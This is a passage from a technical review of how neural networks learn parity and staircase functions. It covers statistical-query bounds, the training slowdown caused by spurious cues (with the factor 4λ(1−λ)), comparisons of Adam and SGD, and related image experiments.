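EGD reduced the number of epochs by a factor of between 15 and 72. It reduced training time by less, a factor of between 2.5 and 14, because each step requires a singular value decomposition. A version that needs less computation, because it only rescales each column of the gradient, was also faster than SGD at degrees 2 and 3 but did not reach 95% accuracy at degree 4.

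These results show a large constant-factor improvement, but not whether the exponent changes. Each degree appears with only one value of n, and the learning rate differs between rows. With ordinary SGD, the degree-2 parity even took the longest to learn. Measuring the exponent would require timing both methods at several values of n with k fixed. The accompanying theory doesn't settle this either, because Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob prove their speed-up only for a linear model with two inputs.

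EGD computes its update from the same gradient as SGD, and rescaling a gradient adds no information about S. If the gradient contains only approximate averages, the statistical-query lower bound of about n^k queries applies to both methods. A better optimizer could still lower the exponent if SGD's training time grows faster than the bound, as the measurements at larger n suggest. With batches of 32, however, the bound does not strictly apply to either method.

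### How close the bounds come

The bounds are most accurate about the effect of degree. The exponents in both the measured times at small n and the best proven upper bounds grow in proportion to k, and for networks of constant width, sign SGD needs the same power of n as the lower bound. The scaling experiments mostly used n of 40 or less, and the measured exponent was already increasing as n grew, so they provide much weaker evidence about large n.

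The bounds are much less informative about actual training times. For n = 51 and k = 4, there are 249,900 candidate sets, and the gradient of one neuron gives the answers to 51 queries. The statistical-query bound therefore requires about 4,900 examples to find S from that gradient, whereas the Fourier gap of the majority function requires about 870,000, nearly 180 times as many. At degree 6, the ratio is about 670. These ratios hardly change with n, so they don't affect the exponent, but they can mean that a run takes hours instead of minutes.

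The bounds also don't describe how training times vary between runs. Barak and colleagues timed a million runs and found that some took far longer than the median, but none finished almost immediately. By contrast, a random search that tests one set per step would be more likely to succeed on the first step than on any other. Most of the variation came from the initial weights. Runs that started from the same weights had similar loss curves even when they were trained on different random examples. Wider networks had fewer very slow runs, since they contain more neurons with different starting weights.

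## How much gradient an easy cue leaves for the core feature

A cue on other coordinates starts to slow learning of the core feature once the network has learned the cue and makes few errors. The cue doesn't change the core feature's degree, or its gradient signal at the start of training. Qiu and colleagues estimate the slowdown for a two-layer ReLU network trained on the logistic loss. They compare the first gradients for the cue and the core feature, calculate the network's output once it has learned the cue, then recalculate the gradient for the core feature.

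### The first gradient

Let the core feature be a parity of k coordinates and the cue a parity of d other coordinates, with k and d both even. The network again outputs zero at the start, so each entry of the population gradient is, up to a factor, the average of the label times a function of the input. The inputs are no longer uniform, because the cue multiplies the probability of each input by 1 + ρ · cue(x) · core(x). But the label y equals core(x), and its square is 1, so for any function h

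average of y · h(x) with the cue = uniform average of [core(x) + ρ · cue(x)] · h(x)

The first gradient is therefore the sum of two gradients on uniform inputs, one with the core feature as its label and the other, multiplied by ρ, with the cue as its label. Both consist of the majority coefficients that Barak and colleagues used for parities without a cue.

The table below gives the first descent step, before multiplication by the learning rate, for n = 51, a core feature of degree 6, and a neuron whose first-layer and second-layer weights all equal 1. The entries are in millionths.

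| Coordinate | No cue | Cue of degree 4, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| In the core feature | 73.1 | 131.6 |
| In the cue | −8.1 | −924.7 |
| Irrelevant | −8.1 | 50.4 |

The cue adds 58.5 to the entries for both core and irrelevant coordinates, so the difference between them stays at about 81. This difference, the core feature's Fourier gap, doesn't depend on λ. The cue coordinates differ from the irrelevant ones by 975, or 12 times as much. A learner that averages first gradients can therefore identify the cue with roughly 1/144 as many examples as it needs for the core feature. A degree-2 cue would have a gap about 560 times the core feature's.

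Ignoring constants, the cue's gap is about ρ · n^((k−d)/2) times the core feature's. If the two have the same degree, the factor is ρ, so the cue's gap is never larger. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a cue slows learning only when λ is high enough for the cue's gradient to exceed the core feature's. In the table's example, however, the cue's gradient is already larger once λ is above about 0.53. Unless the degrees are almost equal, the first gradient can't explain why a delay would appear only at much higher λ.

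Qiu and colleagues then prove that a network can learn the cue first under a modified training procedure, which takes one large step on the first layer, sets the weights with below-average gradients to zero, and then trains only the second layer. They summarise the number of examples needed as n^O(d)/λ. The cue's gradient is roughly proportional to ρ, and the batch size in their proof depends on the inverse square of that gradient, so for weak cues the number of examples grows more like 1/ρ².

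LaBonte and Muthukumar find the same pattern with ordinary SGD and random initial weights, for an XOR core feature and a one-coordinate cue. The early gradient for the cue is proportional to λ − 1/2, while the one for the core feature has no explicit factor of λ. Both sets of weights can grow exponentially, but the cue's head start is larger by a factor of about √n, which matches n^((k−d)/2) for k = 2 and d = 1.

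### What the network outputs after learning the cue

Suppose the network can use only the cue coordinates. The cue contains everything these coordinates reveal about the label, so the best output has the form z · cue(x) for some number z. Let φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which the logistic loss treats as the probability that the network assigns to the label predicted by the cue. The cue is right on a share λ of examples, so the population loss, apart from the factor 2, is

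−λ · log φ(z) − (1 − λ) · log φ(−z)

Its slope with respect to z is φ(z) − λ. The loss is lowest where this slope is zero, which gives

z = log( λ / (1 − λ) )

At λ = 0.9, z is log 9, or about 2.2, and the network assigns 90% probability to the label that the cue predicts, which matches how often that label is correct. Learning the cue reduces the loss by about 53%, and only the core feature can remove the rest.

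### The gradient that remains

Qiu and colleagues next assume that the cue and the core feature occupy separate parts of the network. One part has learned the cue and outputs log(λ/(1−λ)) · cue(x). The other part has to learn the core feature and still outputs approximately zero.

An example's contribution to the gradient depends on the slope of its loss. Because the loss includes a factor of 2, the size of the slope is twice the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. At the start of training, the size of the slope is 1 for every example. Once the network has learned the cue, it is 2(1 − λ) in the majority group, where cue and label agree, and 2λ in the minority group, where they disagree.

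At λ = 0.9, these values are 0.2 and 1.8. Among 1,000 examples, the 900 in the majority group have a combined weight of 180, and so do the 100 in the minority group. The total weight has fallen from 1,000 to 360. The two groups now count equally, which makes the weighted inputs uniform, as they would be at λ = 0.5. The gradient for the second part of the network is therefore the gradient it would receive without a cue, multiplied by

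4λ(1 − λ) = 1 − ρ²

which is 0.36 in this example. The factor is the same for every weight in that part of the network. The cue coordinates now look just like irrelevant ones, so neurons in the second part have no reason to learn the cue again.

The slowdown weakens as the network learns the core feature. Suppose the second part outputs γ · core(x). For each value of γ, Qiu and colleagues numerically find the best output for the cue and recalculate the remaining gradient. Solving their equation for λ = 0.9 gives a factor of 0.36 at γ = 0, 0.48 at γ = 1 and 0.55 at γ = 2. For large γ, the factor approaches √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.6. The slowdown is therefore strongest during the long initial plateau, when the core feature's gradient is already small.

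The output for the cue also falls as γ grows, and by Qiu and colleagues' equation it approaches half its original value (1.1 at λ = 0.9) as γ becomes infinite. A network that minimises this loss therefore still relies partly on the cue even when it has learned the core feature very well. Qiu and colleagues describe the output as approaching zero, which does not match their equation.

### Whether cue and core feature stay separate

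In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, neurons divided into two groups, one with large weights on the cue coordinates and the other with large weights on the core coordinates. They do not prove that this must happen, which they consider particularly hard to show. They argue that a cue neuron receives no gradient on its core coordinates if each of its cue weights is larger than all its core weights combined. The argument requires that the core coordinates never affect whether the neuron is active. That may not hold when the cue has several coordinates, because the contributions of the cue coordinates can nearly cancel on some inputs.

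LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a simplified model in which one neuron contains both features. After the neuron has learned the cue, its weights for the core feature grow exponentially at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) · log( λ / (1 − λ) )

The first part is again the factor 4λ(1 − λ), up to a constant. The logarithm appears because learning the cue also increases the neuron's second-layer weight, which speeds up everything else the neuron learns. Between λ = 0.8 and λ = 0.99, 4λ(1 − λ) falls by a factor of 16, but this growth rate falls by a factor of only about 5. If the features shared neurons, the delay would therefore increase less steeply with λ. In the simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar, however, the neurons again divided into two groups when the network learned both features.

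LaBonte and Muthukumar also prove a theorem about a whole training run, which Qiu and colleagues do not attempt. It covers a two-layer ReLU network trained on the logistic loss and does not assume that the features stay separate. It requires the share of minority examples to shrink faster than 1/log n as n grows. The network's accuracy then approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group after about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without a cue.

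The factor 1 − ρ² leads to a similar conclusion. When minority examples are rare, this factor is about four times their share of the data, so under the theorem's conditions the slowdown eventually exceeds any fixed number, and a run of the usual length is too short. The theorem doesn't establish how long the network would need to learn the core feature, or whether it eventually would. For a constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar's only evidence comes from the simplified model and simulations.

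### Other losses and sampling noise

Qiu and colleagues calculate the factor only for the logistic loss and the population gradient. The remaining calculations in this subsection use the same data distribution and assumption about separate parts, but are not from their paper.

With the squared loss, ½(f(x) − y)², the best output based on the cue alone is ρ · cue(x). What remains of the label is core(x) − ρ · cue(x). Multiplying this by the factor in the input probabilities gives

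[core(x) − ρ · cue(x)] · [1 + ρ · cue(x) · core(x)] = (1 − ρ²) · core(x)

because the two terms containing only the cue cancel. The core feature's gradient therefore falls by exactly the same factor as with the logistic loss.

The correlation loss, −y · f(x), instead has slope −y whatever the network outputs, so learning the cue doesn't reduce the core feature's gradient. The cue's gradient doesn't shrink either, and the output for the cue keeps growing without limit. Several of the theorems about learning parities use this loss, so adding a cue to their settings would not reproduce the slowdown that Qiu and colleagues describe.

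A smaller gradient does not by itself mean that the network needs more examples, since the sampling noise may shrink as well. For both the logistic and the squared loss, the slope on a single example has a size of 2(1 − λ) with probability λ and 2λ with probability 1 − λ. Its average square is

λ · 4(1 − λ)² + (1 − λ) · 4λ² = 4λ(1 − λ)

so the variance of the noise also falls by the factor 1 − ρ². The number of examples needed to detect a signal is proportional to this variance divided by the square of the signal. The variance contributes one factor of 1 − ρ² and the squared signal contributes two, so the number of examples grows as 1/(1 − ρ²), not as its square. At λ = 0.99, that is about 25 times as many examples instead of about 640 times as many.

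| Cue agreement λ | Cue correlation ρ | Output for the cue (logistic loss) | Remaining gradient | Increase in steps or examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 19% | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.6 | 4% | 25 times |

Most of this increase is the time it takes to collect enough minority examples, those on which the cue is wrong. If the network needs N examples without a cue, the cue would be wrong on about N/2 of them. At λ = 0.99, the network needs about 25N examples, of which about N/4 are minority examples.

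A higher learning rate would compensate for the smaller gradient but also amplify the noise, so it couldn't reduce the number of examples needed. Giving minority examples more weight has the same limitation. If both groups count equally and the average weight is 1, the core feature's gradient returns to its full size, but the variance of the noise rises to 1/(1 − ρ²) times its value without the cue, so the network still needs 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many examples.

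The degree of the cue doesn't appear in this factor. It affects only when the slowdown begins, since the core feature keeps its full gradient until the network has learned the cue. Suppose the core feature would take time T to learn without a cue, and the network learns the cue at time T₀. The total time is then roughly

T₀ + (T − T₀) / (1 − ρ²)

At λ = 0.9, a cue that the network learns almost immediately makes training about 2.8 times as long, and a cue learned halfway through makes it about 1.9 times as long. Qiu and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why simpler cues cause longer delays. But the network usually learns even a cue only two degrees below the core feature in a small fraction of the time it needs for the core feature, so the estimate predicts similar delays for all cues that are much easier than the core feature.

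All these increases are small compared with the effect of degree. Raising a parity's degree by two multiplies the number of examples needed to find it by about n², ignoring constants. With the signs of the gradients included, the Fourier gap for n = 51 is about 15 times larger at degree 4 than at degree 6, so the number of examples rises by a factor of about 225. A cue would have the same effect only if it were wrong on about one example in 900. The factor from raising the degree also grows with n, while the factor from a cue does not.

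### A cue that never fails

When λ = 1, there are no minority examples, and 4λ(1 − λ) is zero. With the squared loss, a network that outputs the cue makes no errors on the training distribution, so its gradient is zero. The core feature has its usual Fourier gap at the start of training, but the network can use that gap only until it has learned the cue.

With the logistic loss, the best output for the cue is infinite, so the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. Suppose the output for the cue is a single adjustable number z. Gradient descent increases z at a rate of about e^(−z), so after t steps z is about log t and the slope is about 1/t. These slopes add up to about log t. By this estimate, a million steps provide about as much total gradient for the core feature as 14 steps at full strength.

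Early experiments were consistent with this. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data in which each of several features predicted the label perfectly. In one dataset, a single straight cut could separate the classes using the simplest feature, while each of the others required a classifier with five linear pieces. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied only on the simplest feature, and changing the others did not affect their predictions. When the researchers removed the simplest feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the harder ones, so the networks were able to learn them.

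### The statistical-query bound with a cue

A learner that doesn't follow its remaining error need not be slowed down. The statistical-query bound shows this after a small change to its proof, given in the calculation below. The original proof assumed that the learner knew the input distribution. With a cue, that distribution depends on the unknown set S, because the core feature and the cue agree more often than chance.

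As before, any query can be written as a(x) + y · b(x). With the cue, its average is the uniform average of

[a(x) + core(x) · b(x)] · [1 + ρ · cue(x) · core(x)]

Multiplying this out gives

a(x) + ρ · cue(x) · b(x) + core(x) · [b(x) + ρ · cue(x) · a(x)]

The first two terms don't involve the core feature, so the answer depends on S only through the correlation between the core parity and the function b(x) + ρ · cue(x) · a(x). The query's values a(x) + b(x) and a(x) − b(x) both lie between −1 and 1, so |a(x)| + |b(x)| ≤ 1. Since ρ is at most 1, the new function also lies between −1 and 1.

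Parseval's identity then applies as it did without a cue. No query can detect more than 1/τ² candidate sets, whatever the value of λ, even if the learner knows the cue in advance. The bound changes only because the d cue coordinates cannot belong to S, which reduces the number of candidates from C(n, k) to C(n−d, k). For n = 50, k = 10 and a cue of degree 2, the number falls from about 10.3 billion to 6.5 billion.

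The simplest method for finding S is to test every candidate parity in turn. This isn't affected either, because the label's correlations with the candidates are the same at every λ. It works even at λ = 1, where gradient descent on the squared loss has no gradient left. If the learner knows the cue and ρ is large enough, it doesn't need labels, since it can search for the parity whose correlation with the cue is ρ.

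Gradient descent does worse because of the queries it makes. Once it has learned the cue with the squared loss, each gradient entry is an average of [y − ρ · cue(x)] · h(x), where h is a derivative of the network's output. This is a query with b(x) = h(x) and a(x) = −ρ · cue(x) · h(x). Substituting these into b(x) + ρ · cue(x) · a(x) gives (1 − ρ²) · h(x), which is the same loss of signal as before. A query for the average of y · h(x) would keep the whole signal. The cue therefore makes the problem harder for learners that train on their remaining error, but not for every learner that uses statistical queries.

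### Cues that share coordinates with the core feature

These calculations assume that the cue and the core feature have no coordinates in common. A cue built from the core feature's own coordinates can make learning much faster. The standard example is the staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, in which each term adds one coordinate. Once a network has found x₁, it needs to find only one more coordinate to learn x₁x₂. *The staircase property* (2021) proves that a certain class of networks learns such functions in polynomial time. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this structure by the *leap*, which is roughly the largest number of new coordinates a network must find at once. They conjecture that the training time grows as n^max(leap, 2), up to logarithmic factors, and prove a version for certain functions of Gaussian inputs under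 additional assumptions about SGD. A parity of degree 10 has a leap of 10. If the cue is the parity of five of those ten coordinates, the first gradient is the same as for the label core(x) + ρ · cue(x) on uniform inputs, which has a leap of 5. The conjecture then suggests a training time of about n⁵ instead of n¹⁰, a gain far larger than the constant factor 1/(1 − ρ²) that the network loses once it has learned the cue.

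## Boolean experiments that measure the delay

The slowdown factor 1/(1 − ρ²) describes an idealised network that has already learned the cue and keeps the two features in separate neurons. In the first systematic measurements of the delay, Qiu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on their Boolean data and recorded how long each took to learn the core feature. They varied both the difficulty of the cue and its agreement with the label.

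### Design of the experiments

The standard network had two layers and 100 neurons. Qiu and colleagues trained it on the logistic loss using SGD with a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 64 fresh examples and no weight decay. They also used momentum of 0.5, so each step includes half of the previous one. They counted time in epochs of 10,000 examples, or about 156 steps. They drew the initial weights from PyTorch's default uniform distribution.

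The experiments measured progress by the correlation between the network's predictions and the core feature on uniform inputs, where the cue is useless. They recorded when this *core correlation* reached 0.95, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy. A network that only outputs the cue has a core correlation of 0, even if it labels 90% of its training data correctly. A network that makes no errors on the majority group must still label 95% of the minority group correctly to reach the target.

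The main Boolean experiments were repeated 30 times for each setting and included a control at λ = 0.5. For parities, the input always had 20 coordinates, so changing the cue's degree did not change how hard the core feature was to learn without the cue. In many experiments, the cue had degree 4 and the core feature had degree 10, which left six irrelevant coordinates.

The other experiments used *threshold staircase functions*. Such a function is +1 when the staircase sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + … is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Its degree is the number of terms in the sum. It is much easier to learn than a parity of the same degree because it correlates with every term of the sum. At degree 14, its correlation with the first term, x₁, is about 0.21. Qiu and colleagues often paired a cue of degree 7 with a core feature of degree 14.

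### Results with fresh examples

Simpler cues caused longer delays, but even a cue almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning substantially, which Qiu and colleagues found remarkable. Increasing λ had little effect up to about 0.8, but training time rose steeply beyond that. With parities and λ above 0.9, networks also improved more slowly after leaving the initial plateau. Even at λ = 0.99, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly. Deeper networks behaved the same way.

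The order of learning depended on the type of function. With parities of degree 4 and 10 at λ = 0.9, the network learned the cue first and the core feature later. With staircases, it learned parts of both at the same time. The neurons that eventually learned the core feature were those whose weights had not jumped when the network learned the cue.

Parity runs also varied widely when λ was high and the cue was complex, whereas staircase runs were consistent. The parity runs may have varied because a complex parity takes nearly as long to learn as the core feature, so the initial weights may determine which the network learns first. A run that learns the core feature first would have almost no delay.

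### Can the first gradient explain the threshold?

Qiu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the sharp rise above λ = 0.8. One is the comparison of initial gradients, which already looked doubtful for a core feature of degree 6. The table below repeats the calculation for the experiments' core feature of degree 10, with n = 21 instead of 20 because the majority formula requires an odd number of inputs:

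| Degree of the cue | Cue's gap is larger when λ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.501 |
| 4 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.82 |

For a cue of degree 4, the crossing point is far below λ = 0.8, where the cue's gap is 12 times the core feature's. The first gradient could explain a threshold near 0.8 for a cue of degree 8, but not for the easier cues, which cause the longest delays.

The calculation assumes that initial weights are +1 or −1, while the experiments used continuous values. Initial weights can matter a great deal for high-degree parities. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the full parity in polynomial time if its initial weights are ±1 with only small perturbations. With Gaussian initial weights, noisy gradient descent fails, as Shoshani and Shamir also proved. The crossing points in the experiments may therefore differ from those in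 the table. But to move the crossing for a degree-4 cue from 0.52 to 0.8, the ratio between the two gaps at full cue correlation would have to fall from about 20 to 1.7.

Random signs in the initial weights probably increase the cue's advantage. The one-step proofs require a neuron's initial weights on the relevant coordinates to all have the same sign. This happens with probability 1/8 for a parity of degree 4 and 1/512 for a parity of degree 10, so a network of 100 neurons starts with about 12 such neurons for the cue and usually none for the core feature. The networks still learned the core feature, so they must have done so in a way that these proofs do not describe.

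### Comparing the calculated and measured delays

The other explanation that Qiu and colleagues give is that a high λ makes it harder for gradient descent to "unlearn" the neurons that compute the cue. Their slowdown factor, 1/(1 − ρ²), produces a curve that looks like a threshold without any separate change in the initial gradient. The factor increases training time by only 4% at λ = 0.6 and 19% at 0.7, but it roughly doubles the time at 0.85 and then rises steeply. When training times vary between runs, the smaller increases are easy to miss, so a smooth curve can look flat up to about 0.8.

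The factor also explains why networks eventually learn the core feature at λ = 0.99, where a small part of the gradient remains. However, this compares only the shapes of the predicted and measured delays. A stricter test would divide the median training time at each λ by the time at λ = 0.5 and compare the ratio with the formula. Qiu and colleagues describe their theory as consistent with the experiments but do not make this comparison.

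The cue's degree enters only through the earlier estimate of the total time, T₀ + (T − T₀)/(1 − ρ²), where T₀ is the time for the cue and T the time for the core feature without a cue. If both times are inversely proportional to the square of the Fourier gap, the estimates for a core feature of degree 10 at λ = 0.9 are as follows:

| Degree of the cue | Time to learn the cue, as a share of T | Total time, compared with no cue |
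|---|---|---|
| 2 | less than 0.01% | 2.8 times |
| 4 | 0.4% | 2.8 times |
| 6 | 9% | 2.6 times |
| 8 | 63% | 1.7 times |

These estimates agree with two of the findings. The delay shortens as the cue becomes more complex, and even a degree-8 cue adds about 65% to the training time. But the estimated delays in the table are almost the same for degrees 2 and 4. If the simplest cues cause a noticeably longer delay than slightly harder ones, as the general finding suggests, the formula doesn't explain why.

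The formula may also leave out a delay at the end of training. Suppose the network's output is γ · core(x) plus a multiple of the cue. On minority examples the two parts have opposite signs, so the prediction is right only if the core feature's part is larger. Without a cue, any positive γ would be enough. If the output for the cue always takes its best value for the current γ, then the equations of Qiu and colleagues imply that γ must reach

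½ · log( (3λ − 1) / (1 − λ) )

before the network classifies the minority group correctly. This is about 1.0 at λ = 0.8, 1.4 at λ = 0.9 and 2.6 at λ = 0.99. The extra time is probably small for parities if most of the training time is the plateau before γ starts to grow. It could still contribute to the slower improvement after the plateau that Qiu and colleagues saw at λ above 0.9.

The formula is less suitable for staircases because it assumes that the network fully learns the cue before starting on the core feature, and with staircases the two phases overlap. Staircases of even degree are also unbalanced, because a sum of zero counts as +1. At degree 14, the function is +1 on about 60% of inputs, while the calculations assume 50%.

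The formula also assumes that cue neurons do not reduce the number of neurons available to learn the core feature. If cue neurons can no longer learn the core feature, as Qiu and colleagues argue, a small network might never learn it. The delay would then depend on width, which the factor 4λ(1 − λ) does not include.

The experiments agree with the prediction that a network continues to use the cue after learning the core feature. At high λ, the cue remained easy to recover from the network's hidden layer after long training, but at λ of about 0.6 it gradually became harder to recover. In one parity experiment, last-layer weights averaged 1.53 for core neurons and 0.97 for cue neurons. Qiu and colleagues then retrained only the last layer on data with λ = 0.5, where the cue does not predict the label, and the averages fell to 0.57 and 0.01. This shows that the network had been relying on the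 cue and stopped doing so after retraining.

### When the dataset is fixed

The network only needs more time when it trains on fresh examples, but with a fixed dataset the delay often became a lasting error. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 parity examples with cues of different degrees, and on 40,000 examples at different values of λ. Many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the result depended heavily on the random initial weights. Final performance was much worse when λ was above 0.9.

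About 40 random examples are enough to identify a parity of degree 10 among 20 coordinates, so the failures must come from the training method rather than a lack of information. One plausible mechanism is that the network memorises the minority examples. A two-layer network with 100 neurons and 20 inputs has about 2,200 weights and biases, while a dataset of 40,000 examples contains only about 400 minority examples at λ = 0.99. Once the network has fitted these individually, the loss is close to zero and hardly any gradient is left for learning the core feature.

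In a harder staircase experiment, Qiu and colleagues used 60,000 examples, a cue of degree 10 and a core feature of degree 14. The final core correlation was 0.76 without a cue and 0.56 with a cue at λ = 0.9, which correspond to accuracies of 88% and 78% on balanced data. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised the correlation only from 0.56 to 0.62. Most of the drop in correlation therefore came from the hidden layer, which learned the core feature less well than it would have without the cue.

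No theorem about cues covers this situation yet. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof assumes fresh minibatches at every step, and they say reusing data would require different techniques. Their analysis also covers only one core feature and one cue, although several may compete in practice.

### Adam and SGD on the same kind of data

The experiments on fresh Boolean data used SGD. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared SGD with Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and its square. At each step, Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second. If every gradient for a weight were ten times smaller, SGD's steps would be too, but Adam's would stay the same size.

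Vasudeva and colleagues used staircases with 50 coordinates, a core feature of degree 8 and a single coordinate as the cue, with λ = 0.9. The network had three layers of width 20 and trained for 80,000 passes over 10,000 fixed examples. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer and averaged the results over five runs.

Their main measure was the *decoded correlation*, which Qiu and colleagues also used. To calculate it, the researchers retrain only the last layer to predict either the core feature or the cue, then measure how well it does on uniform inputs. The result shows how much of each feature the hidden layers contain. The following table gives the values at the end of training for four choices of initial weights:

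| Initial weights | Core feature, SGD | Core feature, Adam | Cue, SGD | Cue, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (PyTorch default) | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Normal, 1% of standard size | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Normal, 10% of standard size | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Normal, standard size | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

Adam learned the core feature better than SGD in every case, and its results hardly depended on the initial weights. The training curves, recorded for normal initial weights of standard size, show that both optimizers learned the cue early. Adam then quickly forgot most of the cue as it learned the core feature, while SGD kept the cue and learned the core feature only gradually and partially.

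The main comparison uses the standard-size normal weights, which gave SGD its worst result. At the lowest training loss that both optimizers reached, test accuracy was 89.6% for SGD and 97.9% for Adam, and the decoded core correlations were 0.51 and 0.87. If the test and training examples follow the same distribution, SGD did no better than a network that outputs only the cue, which would score 90%. With PyTorch's default weights, the core correlations at equal training loss were much closer, at 0.75 and 0.84.

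Vasudeva and colleagues found a larger difference between SGD and Adam under the default weights when they raised the core feature's degree to 9. At equal training loss, the decoded core correlation was 0.23 for SGD and 0.70 for Adam. Degree 9 is also a cleaner test than degree 8, where a sum of zero counts as +1. This makes the core feature +1 on 64% of inputs, so a constant prediction already has a correlation of 0.27.

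These experiments measure how well each network learned from a fixed dataset, not how long the delay was. They all use λ = 0.9, and without a comparison at λ = 0.5, they can't distinguish resistance to the cue from a general advantage of Adam on staircase functions. They also don't include parities, where the first gradient for the core feature is much weaker.

The theory in the same paper shows that gradient descent can prefer a simple rule even when the gradient does not shrink after a network learns the cue. Vasudeva and colleagues analyse inputs with two informative coordinates, where one class forms a single Gaussian cluster and the other forms two. A straight line based on the first coordinate separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and uses both coordinates. They prove that gradient descent aligns every neuron with the first coordinate. Sign descent, which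 is Adam without the running averages, moves the weights on both coordinates by equal amounts, so some neurons also learn to use the second one. The theorems assume unlimited data and the correlation loss, whose slope stays the same however well the network has learned the easy coordinate, so learning that coordinate does not reduce the gradient for anything else.

### What the choice of optimizer changes

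For Adam, the slowdown from a cue should be smaller than 1/(1 − ρ²) when the size of the steps limits training. In the earlier calculation of signal and noise, learning the cue at λ = 0.9 reduces the core feature's signal to 36% of its original size but the sampling noise only to 60%. Early in training the noise is much larger than the signal, so the number Adam divides by also falls to about 60% of its original size. The systematic part of each step is then about 0.36/0.6, or 60%, of what it would be without a cue, compared with 36% for SGD. At λ = 0.99, the values are about 20% for Adam and 4% for SGD.

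Adam divides the signal and the noise by the same number, so it can't reduce the number of examples needed to tell them apart. When sampling noise limits training, both optimizers still need 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many fresh examples. Measuring both optimizers' training times on fresh data at several values of λ would show which of these limits matters in practice.

Lower bounds differ in whether they allow such rescaling. The statistical-query bound applies to Adam and egalitarian gradient descent as much as to SGD if the gradients contain the errors that the proof assumes, and so does Shamir's argument. In the proof by Kou and colleagues, sign SGD, a close relative of Adam, matches the statistical-query bound but does not beat it.

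Other bounds depend on the form of the update. Barzilai and Shamir's proof relies on every SGD step adding a multiple of the current input to a neuron's weights. Adam rescales each weight separately, so the theorem does not cover it. Abbe and Sandon's bound adds noise of a fixed size to plain gradient steps, and it would have to be recalculated for an optimizer that enlarges small gradients before the noise is added. The factor 4λ(1 − λ) still describes the gradient under Adam, but it gives the training time only for an optimizer whose steps are proportional to the gradient.

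## Delays in image data and pretrained networks

The lower bounds can't be used to estimate how long a network needs to learn a core feature in images. The Fourier expansion assumes uniform ±1 inputs, and pixels don't have that distribution, so nobody can calculate the degree of the function that separates photographs of trucks from those of cars. The counting arguments also need many possible targets, whereas an image task has only one.

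The slowdown from a cue is easier to carry over to images, because the factor 4λ(1 − λ) does not depend on the degree. The Boolean argument works the same way if each picture has two halves, one showing the core feature and the other the cue, and the halves are related only through their classes. At λ = 0.95, learning the core feature should then take about 5.3 times as long once the network has learned the cue. However, the argument assumes fresh examples, and networks are usually trained on the same few thousand pictures many times.

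### Slow, missing and unused features

When a network trained on a fixed dataset fails on minority examples, it may need more training to learn the core feature. It may also have run out of useful gradient, or of training time, without learning the feature. Or its hidden layers may contain the core feature while its last layer gives too much weight to the cue. Low accuracy looks the same in each case, so telling them apart takes further measurements:

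| Outcome | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Slower learning | The network takes longer to reach the same accuracy with the cue than without it |
| Never learning within the budget | When training ends, a new last layer still cannot predict the core feature |
| Learning without using | A new last layer predicts the core feature well, but the original network fails on minority examples |

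The Boolean experiments with fresh examples measured slower learning directly. Most image studies report accuracy at the end of training, so they are mainly evidence about the other two outcomes.

### Trucks and cars with a second picture

Qiu and colleagues built image data that resemble their Boolean data. Each example combined a photograph of a truck or a car, which determined the label, with a second picture as the cue. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images. From easiest to hardest, the cues were a handwritten 0 or 1, a handwritten 7 or 9 (both from MNIST), and a dress or a coat from Fashion-MNIST. At λ = 0.95, a dataset of 10,000 photographs has about 500 minority examples.

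The network was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, trained with Adam. When it started from random weights, harder cues reduced its final performance less, as in the staircase experiments. Its core correlation stayed well below 0.9, so it was not possible to measure the time to reach 0.95, the measure used with Boolean data. The results agree with the theory on the direction of the effect but do not test the predicted factor of 5.3.

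The same network behaved differently when it started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Neither the cue's difficulty nor its agreement with the label had much effect, and the network's predictions correlated only weakly with the cue throughout training.

An experiment on a harder dataset helps to separate how well the hidden layers learn the core feature from how well the last layer uses it. The core feature was whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the cue was whether it showed a truck or a car. A network trained from scratch reached a core correlation of 0.70 at λ = 0.5 but only 0.375 at λ = 0.95. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised the correlation at λ = 0.95 to 0.55, so about half of the loss came from a last layer that did not fully use the core feature. The rest seems to have come from hidden layers that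 had learned the feature less well. In the comparable staircase experiment, retraining recovered less than a third of the loss.

The network did not clearly learn the cue before the core feature on this dataset. If it had, its early mistakes would have been almost exactly the minority examples. Qiu and colleagues tested methods for finding minority examples with a partly trained network. They scored each method by the number of examples in both the predicted and true minority groups, divided by the number in at least one of them. The score stayed below 0.5 throughout training. The formula for the delay therefore fits this dataset less well than the parity data, as with staircases.

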